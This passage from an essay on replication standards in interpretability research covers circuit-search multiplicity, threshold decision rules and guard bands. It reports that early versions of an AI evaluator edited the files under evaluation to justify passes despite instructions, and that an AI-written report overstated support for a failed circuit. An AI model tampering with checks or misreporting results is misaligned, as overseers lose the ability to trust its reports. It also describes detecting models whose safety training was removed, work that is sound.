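The search for a circuit is just as sensitive to its settings. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the dataset, the resulting circuits shared 56% of their connections. They also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. For the greater-than task in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits had only three connections in common, an overlap of 8.6%. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better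 by that measure. On the indirect-object task the overlap fell to 7%, but every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are little evidence of how the model works.

### The multiverse study

Changing one choice at a time does not show what happens when competent researchers differ on several at once. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a set of defensible choices. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful for this only if another analyst with the same model and tools would submit a compatible account.

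Mahale used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and the software library released by Joseph Miller and colleagues. The grid covered seven choices: the objective that guides the search, the type of ablation, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt variant and the seed used to sample the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. The options formed 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed whenever the library ran it, which left 15,840.

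A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about the model. In the main version, the statement described the behaviour as depending mostly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale committed the program, the thresholds and the plan before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each outcome.

More than half of the specifications produced no statement. A rule used the metric and its threshold to select a circuit size, and in 8,279 cases no circuit qualified. The discards were very uneven:

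| Metric | Specifications kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (damage from removing the circuit) | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (performance of the circuit alone) | 877 | 77.9% |

A team that had chosen KL divergence could therefore end up with no circuit, depending on its other choices. Comprehensiveness was a quarter of the grid by design, but because of the discarded specifications it makes up 52% of the 7,561 that produced a statement.

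The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(c) × (n(c) − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications, n(c) is the number that gave statement c, and the sum runs over all statements. F was 73.2%, with a 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. Mahale had set 20% as the level above which the evidence would count as unstable. The most common statement, produced by 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour is distributed and depends mostly on early layers. The next most common, produced by 28%, was that it is sparse and depends mostly on late layers.

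Real analysts tend to copy popular defaults rather than pick settings at random from a grid. Two of them would therefore probably disagree less than 73% of the time, but their agreement would not make the defaults right.

Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone made the same choice on one point.

| Choice made the same for everyone | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|
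| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric reduced the flip rate most, but no single choice came close to eliminating flips. Circuit size was not one of the seven choices, because the threshold rule determined it, but it had a larger effect than any of them. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the flip rate to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits. When Mahale also removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, the rate was 27.1%. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, while at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

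The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections, but differences in size also explain much of this low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1%. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, about 47% of pairs differed too much in size for their overlap to exceed 4%. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the searches found different mechanisms, and the different statements at equal size are better evidence.

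A replication team that searches for the circuit again should fix all seven choices and the circuit's size in advance. If the team tests a published circuit instead, the search settings no longer matter, but the metric and the ablation still do. Vaccaro suggests another option, pre-registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining them. For instance, a plan could require the circuit to pass with both averages and substituted activations, so that a pass does not depend on one contestable choice.

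Mahale's results come from one model and one task. Mahale had committed a plan for a smaller grid of 924 search runs on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, including criteria for what would count as a replication, but had not run the grid when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits, one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, argue that such differences in structure alone are not evidence of different mechanisms, because a search samples from a large family of circuits that all carry out the same computation. In their study, connections found for only one band of word frequencies also improved performance on the others.

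To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search then found differences in both structure and function. In the main experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own frequency band if that advantage was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller advantages.

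Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse were not interchangeable. On each sentence, Mahale recorded whether a circuit gave the right answer, and compared these records between circuits. They agreed on 60.3% of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.015, so knowing where one circuit succeeded gave almost no information about where another would. This score implies a chance agreement of about 59.7%.

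This answers the strongest version of the objection, but not all of it. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end was 51%. If the score compares the two names, as is usual for this task, 51% is no better than guessing. Circuits that cannot do the task are not rival explanations of it. Kappa was also below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. For circuits that accurate, kappa mostly reflects whether they fail on the same few sentences, and two circuits could share a mechanism but fail on different ones. A transfer test like that of Bayat Makou and colleagues, restricted to accurate circuits of equal size, would be more informative.

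The results are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method and its settings fixed, while Mahale changed the method. Circuits found by one method may well be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not.

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found two sets of heads with similar effects in Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. The sets were chosen by different rules and had only 13 of 254 heads in common, but ablating either one badly damaged predictions at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang had also predicted that at least three of four existing measures would agree with their own method about which components mattered, with an overlap above 40%. The overlaps were 7% to 15%, and they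 reported the prediction as failed.

The plan should specify whether the claim is that the identified parts carry out the behaviour or that only those parts do. Finding a different but equally faithful circuit would refute the second claim but not the first.

### Naming the claim exactly

Jacopin's attempt to replicate Anthropic's finding about rhymes shows how a vague claim can turn a failure into a success. The original evidence was a curve. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the planned rhyme word, added a feature for another word, and measured the effect at each position in the prompt. Jacopin divides the finding into three claims:

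- C1: the intervention works at only one position.
- C2: that position is the line break before the line.
- C3: features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Jacopin's seven combinations satisfied C1 but not C2, because the effect peaked at the end of the prompt. An older set of 444 tests gave the same result, with all 247 detectable effects peaking there. In an earlier paper, Jacopin had described such a result as a replication of Anthropic's curve.

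Passing C1 establishes little. In a control, randomly chosen features also usually had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though this effect was much smaller. The peak's location therefore depends largely on where an intervention can most directly influence the next word, and a model that chose its rhymes at the last moment would pass C1 too.

The choice of metric could also have produced a misleading success. In one small Qwen model, the intervention raised the probability of the new word 33,860-fold, but only to 0.9%. The probability exceeded 10% in only two of the seven combinations. A replicator who left the intervention's strength and the added feature open could have obtained almost any size of effect. The original report gave no strength, and Jacopin found that the best strength varied 25-fold. In the same Qwen model, replacing the added feature with a similar one had raised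 the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

To test C2 more fairly, Jacopin stopped the prompt at the line break, intervened there and let the model write the whole line. In one version of Gemma 2 2B, the added word, "around", became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. By the pre-registered measure, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme group rose only from 21 to 38, not enough to meet the criterion for success. Even that rise was misleading, because the intervention had put "around" in some lines, which then ended by repeating it or rhyming with it. Among lines without "around", the count fell from 17 to zero.

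Jacopin devised that recount after seeing the data, and reported it as exploratory next to the registered result. Another criterion in the plan, that random features should not raise the target word's probability more than tenfold, proved unworkable because they often did so for common words with tiny starting probabilities. Jacopin replaced it with an absolute limit and disclosed the change. The replacement is sensible, but meeting a limit chosen after the results cannot count as a pre-registered pass.

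The last experiment needed no extracted features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme. He copied the activations at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, and had Gemma write the next line. Gemma used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that chance could explain. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%, and Anthropic's intervention had succeeded on 70% of 25 poems, so an effect of that size was clearly absent here.

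C1 therefore replicated, but C2 and C3 did not. If the plan had only required the replication to "reproduce the curve", the result would have counted as a success. The last experiment covers only Gemma because no other model rhymed reliably enough.

### Automated checks

A plan protects readers only if the researchers follow it, and checking that takes time. The AI evaluator built by Bai and colleagues compares a project's plan with its code, reruns the experiments and checks whether the results support the conclusions. In about 23% of the 30 projects, the code did not match the plan. One AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another report, removing the proposed circuit did less damage than removing random components (0.73 times as much).

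Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the experts had missed, mostly problems that appeared only when it ran the code. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average in versions that could not run code. The evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes for an AI-generated project and about an hour for one made by humans, while people averaged 2.2 hours.

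The 51 extra failures warrant some caution. The evaluator ran three times, and an item failed if any run failed it. If each run independently failed a sound item 5% of the time, the combined result would fail a sound item 14% of the time. The experts were three of the paper's authors, one per project. They did rate the evaluator's findings above 4.7 out of 5.

The evaluator also missed 20 failures that people caught. In one, a report gave a neuron's effect as an average over a whole task when the figure came from only one part of the task. More worryingly, early versions of the evaluator sometimes edited the files under evaluation to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted the evaluator's access to files and used version control to detect changes. A replication team could do the same by giving the evaluator a read-only copy and comparing the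 files' identifiers before and after the evaluation.

Human-written projects usually came without a plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted one from each published paper. Comparing the code with this extracted plan can show that the code differs from the paper, but not that the researchers changed their threshold before writing the paper. The evaluator would need a plan dated before the run to detect such a change.

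## Judging a result that narrowly misses

A dated plan shows which threshold the researchers chose, but not how to describe a result that narrowly misses it. McCann measured the average KL divergence between the model's outputs and the correct answers at 0.000174 nats, above the limit of 0.0001, and called this a "quantified near-miss". That description is fair only if a value 74% over the limit counts as near.

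### Three measures of closeness

The simplest measure is the ratio of the result to the threshold, 1.74 in this case. It needs no extra data, but it depends on how researchers express the quantity. A correlation of 0.98 is only 1% below a threshold of 0.99, but it leaves twice as much variance unexplained, 4% instead of 2%.

Distance in standard errors shows whether chance could explain the miss. McCann puts the sampling error of B at well under 5% of its value. Taking 5% as the standard error gives 0.0000087 nats, so the distance is

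(0.000174 − 0.0001) / 0.0000087 ≈ 8.5

A model whose true score met the threshold would practically never produce a result 8.5 standard errors above it. Collecting more data would not turn the miss into a pass. Ten times as many samples would cut the standard error to about a third and leave the score near 0.000174, which would then be about 27 standard errors above the threshold. Because the standard error shrinks as samples are added, the number of standard errors is a poor measure of how large a miss is. With enough samples, a score of 0.000101 would also be 8.5 standard errors above the threshold.

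A narrow miss matters in practice only if the excess would change what people do with the result. When there is one correct answer, the probability given to wrong answers is never larger than the divergence. The model therefore gives wrong answers at most 0.0174% of its probability on average, compared with at most 0.01% if it had met the threshold. That difference is unlikely to matter for any use of a bracket counter.

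McCann's miss is therefore moderate as a ratio, far too large for chance to explain, and almost irrelevant in practice.

### Near miss or failure

McCann has a reasonable case for the milder description. The paper reports the score, the ratio and the breakdown by output instead of loosening the threshold. It traces most of the excess to the soft boundaries between neighbouring depths, and the arithmetic supports this. If the depth output had only just met the limit of 0.0001, the average over the three outputs would have been about 0.000086, which would have passed. McCann also notes that the decoy with the damaged depth output scored far higher, which shows that B distinguishes a slightly blurred depth counter from a broken one.

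The case for calling it a failure seems stronger. McCann defined B with one limit, so a score could only pass or fail. The label "near-miss" appears only with the results, where it covers ratios of 1.74 and, for one pair of seeds, 1.90. It has no stated upper bound, so it could also have been used for a score three times the limit.

Knowing why a result missed the threshold is no reason to judge it more leniently. According to McCann, the soft boundaries come from the architecture and affect all ten trained models, including five that share no weights. The miss is therefore systematic, and anyone who repeats the experiment should expect it again. McCann also argued for using the trained model as the spec so that nobody could blame a crude spec for a failure on B, which rules out the most natural excuse. The comparison with the decoy is weak support too, because almost any working model would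 do well in it.

The model failed B by a margin that is real but unimportant for most purposes. "Near miss" fairly describes the size of the failure, but the verdict should still be reported as a fail.

### Decision rules near the threshold

McCann's result is so far from the threshold in standard errors that it fails under any sensible rule. When the true value lies closer, the verdict depends heavily on the rule. For an upper limit, such as a KL threshold, a plan might use any of these:

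- Point estimate: pass if the score is below the threshold.
- Upper bound: pass if the score plus 1.645 standard errors is below the threshold.
- Lower bound: pass if the score minus 1.645 standard errors is below the threshold.

The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

| True value | Point estimate | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors below the threshold | 99.9% | 91% | Almost 100% |
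| 1 below | 84% | 26% | 99.6% |
| Exactly on it | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 above | 16% | 0.4% | 74% |
| 3 above | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 9% |

If the true value is exactly on the threshold, a point estimate passes half the time, because sampling error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Two teams testing the same explanation would then reach opposite verdicts half the time, even if neither made a mistake.

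An explanation passes the upper-bound rule only if the data show that it is good enough, whereas it passes the lower-bound rule unless the data show that it is not. The lower-bound rule therefore has the same weakness as the original equivalence test for circuits, which a circuit could pass easily in a small study. It makes sense only for discarding clearly poor explanations before a proper test.

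The plan also has to specify which confidence bound to use. Eftekharizadeh required the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval to be below the limit of Gate A. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so if the true value were exactly at the limit, a replication would pass about 2.5% of the time, rather than the 5% expected with a one-sided 95% bound.

### Guard bands and a third verdict

Manufacturers face the same problem when they accept or reject parts using imperfect measurements. JCGM 106, a guide that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published in 2012, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band:

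acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band

Suppose a shaft may be at most 10 mm thick and the measurement has a standard error of 0.01 mm. With a guard band of two standard errors, a common choice, the factory accepts only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less. A shaft of exactly 10 mm would pass about 2% of the time. A wider guard band lets through fewer bad parts but rejects more good ones. The guide calls the chance of accepting a bad part the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In a replication, the consumers are the people who rely on the explanation, and the producer is whoever proposed it.

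The upper-bound rule is a guard band of 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.0000087 nats, a score on B would have to be below about 0.000086 to pass.

Metrologists include every known source of error in the uncertainty, not only sampling error. For a claim about the bracket architecture, that includes the variation between seeds. McCann's five seeds differed far more than sampling error could explain, so the guard band would have to be much wider. Testing such a claim against the same threshold would require more seeds or more consistent models.

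A second guard band on the other side of the threshold adds a third verdict, "unresolved". On B, scores below 0.000086 would pass, scores above 0.000114 would fail, and scores in between would be unresolved. McCann's 0.000174 would still fail. If the true value were exactly on the threshold, the result would be unresolved 90% of the time, pass 5% of the time, and fail 5% of the time.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) shows how many results a third verdict, besides pass and fail, can affect. The paper's tool measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests. A separation above 3.5 standard deviations counts as a sign of intact safety training. Messenger scored 14 models on three concepts, using 16 pairs of prompts for each. Of the 42 scores, 26 had a 95% interval that crossed the pass line.

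On the harmful-content concept, eight models pass if only the score counts. If the whole interval has to lie on one side of the threshold, two pass, four fail and eight are unresolved. Six of the original eight passes therefore become unresolved. Four of these six are ordinary instruction-tuned models. The other two were altered by other developers to remove refusals, and they complied with 97% and 100% of harmful test requests. The unresolved verdict would have prevented these two false assurances, but it would also have withheld four correct ones.

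Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. This also helps with a bias in the method, which tends to overstate the separation because it picks the direction and layer that best separate the prompts at hand. One model scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

An "unresolved" category creates a loophole, because a team can avoid failing by collecting too little data. *Before the Choice* closed it by setting a minimum sample in advance. The result would count as insufficient if fewer than 180 pairs of test cases, or fewer than 100 families of related cases, qualified. In the end, 293 pairs from 200 families qualified, so the result could only be "met" or "not met".

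The criterion required the probe to beat all four baselines, and the study closed it as "not met" in November 2026. The probe's accuracy was 17.4 percentage points below the best baseline's, with an interval of 12.9 to 22.0, and that clear loss was enough to fail the criterion. Its differences from two other baselines were close to zero, with intervals reaching about 2 points either way, so those comparisons would have been unresolved on their own.

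A plan should also specify what happens after an unresolved result. For example, it could allow one more batch of data and use a stricter multiplier of 1.96 in both analyses. An explanation exactly at the threshold would then have at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing each analysis, which keeps its total chance of wrongly passing at or below 5%.

### Passing several thresholds at once

A good explanation that faces several tests may miss one by bad luck. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is

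0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

About a third of equally good explanations would miss at least one of the four thresholds. To have a 90% chance of passing all four, an explanation needs a 97.4% chance of passing each one. By the usual sample-size formula, that requires about 50% more samples per test.

Tests of the same explanation are seldom independent. If four tests each have a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is 90% if they always pass or fail together, and 60% if their failures never coincide. In McCann's comparisons between seeds, C and Pr were the same measurement, so that study had at most three separate tests there. Three independent tests with the same 90% chance would all pass 73% of the time.

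Larger samples are a better way to protect good explanations than requiring only three passes out of four. McCann meant each threshold to catch a different kind of failure, so a rule that allows any one failure defeats the purpose. It would raise a good explanation's chance of passing to 95%, but it could also pass an explanation that reproduces the outputs by the wrong mechanism. If such an explanation were certain to fail one test and had a 90% chance on each of the others, it would pass overall 73% of the time.

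The individual tests don't need stricter limits when an explanation must pass all of them. An explanation exactly on one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test under the upper-bound rule, and the other tests can only lower its overall chance. Stricter limits are needed if a single pass is enough, because with four independent tests, an explanation exactly on every threshold would pass at least one 19% of the time.

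### Other results close to the line

Chance could explain some narrow misses. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, 91 of 96 circuits stayed within 5 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on unseen test data. The other five, all on the copying task, missed by a median of 0.9 points, or nine answers in 1,000. On 1,000 prompts, an accuracy gap of 5.9 points has a standard error of at least 0.74 points, so the median miss was at most about 1.2 standard errors.

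These misses occurred even though the search had a guard band. It accepted a cut only if the lower 95% bound on the circuit's accuracy was within the tolerance. With 2,000 validation prompts and an accuracy of around 91%, this adds a margin of about one percentage point. However, the median run made 32 decisions on the same validation prompts. Repeated selection favours circuits that happen to suit those prompts, which may have used up part of the margin.

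A near miss can also look better than it is when a study reports it without the results of related tests. Eftekharizadeh required two ratios to be at least 2.0 before trusting a ranking of the model's components. The first, which divided the effect of the top-ranked components by the effect of randomly chosen components of the same kind, was 1.85. The second, which compared the effect with its spread, was only 0.57, so the measurement was too noisy for the 1.85 to mean much. Without the second ratio, a generous reader might have accepted the 1.85, since the first ratio had been 2.42 on another set of questions.

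Eftekharizadeh also fell short on a sample size. The plan for one model, Qwen3-8B, required 429 questions on which it resisted the misleading cue, but there were only 389. This reduced power from the intended 90% to 86%, so the chance of overlooking a real effect rose from 10% to 14%. Eftekharizadeh reported the shortfall and continued, which seems right. The smaller sample slightly weakens a negative finding for that model and would not have undermined a positive one.

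Narrow passes deserve as much scrutiny as narrow misses but seldom get it. Before testing its probe, *Before the Choice* checked whether the language model answered in the required format, which it did in 1,255 of 1,320 cases (95.08%). If the threshold was 95%, as the paper's description of a narrow pass suggests, two more errors would have made the model fail the check. In Eftekharizadeh's study, one effect in Llama-3.2-1B had an interval just above zero, from 0.0003 to 0.0035, on the data used for selection. On the test data, the estimate was negative and the interval included zero.

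Thresholds derived from the results themselves are the least reliable. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) predicted how a small transformer behaves after some of its components are removed, using a simplified model that ignores certain interactions between components. In the first 14 experiments, the predictions met the study's accuracy criteria whenever the measured interaction was below 6.78 and missed them whenever it was above 9.95. No experiment fell between the two values, which suggested a clean cutoff.

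Khemais then froze the cutoff and applied it to all 39 possible sets of components in the same networks, 25 of them new. Nine sets violated the cutoff, and seven fell inside the supposedly empty band. Three of the original 14 changed sides when Khemais measured them again on new inputs.

Sampling error caused some of the cutoff's failure. When Khemais split the data in half, three of the 39 sets passed on one half and failed on the other, and all three were close to the required 90% agreement between prediction and outcome. But some sets passed with interactions as high as 10.41 and others failed with interactions as low as 4.49, an overlap much too large for sampling error to explain. Khemais withdrew the cutoff and kept the weaker claim that predictions tend to get worse as the interaction grows. The rank correlation between interaction and agreement was −0.83 over all 39 sets and −0.85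 over the 25 new ones.

### Responding to a miss

Legitimate responses to a narrow miss do not change the verdict. Researchers can report the size and error of the miss, look for its cause, and register a new test on new data if the cause suggests a better claim or instrument.

After its probe failed, *Before the Choice* kept the verdict and did not reuse the test data. Exploratory work on the development data showed that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so the failure was more informative about the probe than about the language model. The study then designed a new experiment with a known-answer check, which required the new probe to identify a state on the chosen path at least 80% of the time to count as sensitive enough.

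The probe scored only 40%, below the 80% threshold, so the study classified the main result as inconclusive. Trying other layers raised the score to 75.2%, which was close to the threshold, but this search was made after the failure, so the study did not accept the result. Instead, it generated 3,000 more cases, chose a layer using one group of them, and scored the probe on another. The probe reached 88.6%, with an interval of 85.5% to 91.5%, entirely above the threshold.

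With an adequate instrument, the main measurement was 52.1%, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. The study stopped there. A confirmatory test of the planned size would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting such a small effect.

For the bracket model, a comparable response would start by measuring how much of the divergence comes from positions near the depth boundaries, since McCann doesn't report this. A new plan could then set a separate limit for each output and test it on newly trained seeds, because the existing seeds' scores are already known.

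Raising the threshold to 0.0002 would turn McCann's failure into a pass without any new evidence. So would dropping the depth output from the metric on the grounds that soft boundaries are harmless, because the other two outputs average 0.00008. Either change might have been defensible in the original plan, but once the result is known, the fact that it produces a pass is a reason to distrust it.

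Sampling until the result passes would not have helped McCann, because the true score is almost certainly well above the threshold. But if an explanation's true score is exactly on the threshold, someone who checks the upper-bound rule after every batch, with no limit on the number of batches, will eventually get a pass. An explanation slightly worse than the threshold can also pass this way if an early, noisy check happens to be favourable.

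Trying one method after another has the same effect. Eftekharizadeh treats trying methods on test data until one succeeds as a search, and so doesn't count that success as evidence. For the same reason, the study did not keep strengthening its edits until the model's written explanations changed.

Coding errors are an exception, since a score from faulty code isn't a valid test of the explanation. But people look much harder for mistakes after a failure than after a pass, and fixing only the mistakes that caused failures would bias the results. The plan can require the same code checks whether the result passes or fails.

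Some results are harder to classify. Khemais tested the weaker claim on a new network with a different task and found a rank correlation of −0.90 over 15 sets of components. To get 15 sets, Khemais lowered the cutoff for treating a component as important from 0.25 to 0.15, because the original cutoff left only three. Khemais disclosed the change and reported both versions. The new result supports the claim, but less strongly than it would have if Khemais had set the lower cutoff before examining the network.

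### Estimates without a verdict

Researchers can avoid arguments over near misses by publishing estimates with their intervals and no verdict. Scores of 0.000099 and 0.000101 are practically the same, but only the first passes a threshold of 0.0001. A verdict also does little for readers with different needs. Someone who can tolerate 0.001 nats and someone who needs 0.00001 can both use McCann's 0.000174, but neither learns much from "failed".

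Counting verdicts across studies is also misleading. Suppose ten small replications test an explanation that should pass, and each has a 40% chance of passing it. About six will not pass it, and the tally will look like a refutation, even though the combined estimate from all ten could be clearly on the right side of the threshold. A precise-looking threshold may also rest on weak reasoning, as McCann's justification for 0.0001 did.

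The main reply is that somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the explanation. Without a threshold set in advance, people make that decision after seeing the result, often when they already want a particular answer. Verbal descriptions let them interpret the result loosely. McCann applied "near-miss" to a score 1.9 times the limit, and one of the AI-written reports that Bai and colleagues examined found strong support for a circuit that had kept none of the model's performance. Leaving out the verdict also doesn't stop researchers from choosing a favourable metric or ablation.

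The two proposals are compatible. A replication can report the estimate, its interval and whether the result met the threshold set in advance, and a reader who rejects that threshold can apply another. In early exploratory work, where nobody has a good basis for a threshold and no decision depends on one, reporting only the estimate is probably better than setting an arbitrary threshold. A study that claims to have replicated an explanation also needs to report whether the result passed, because the claim means little unless some results would have counted against it.
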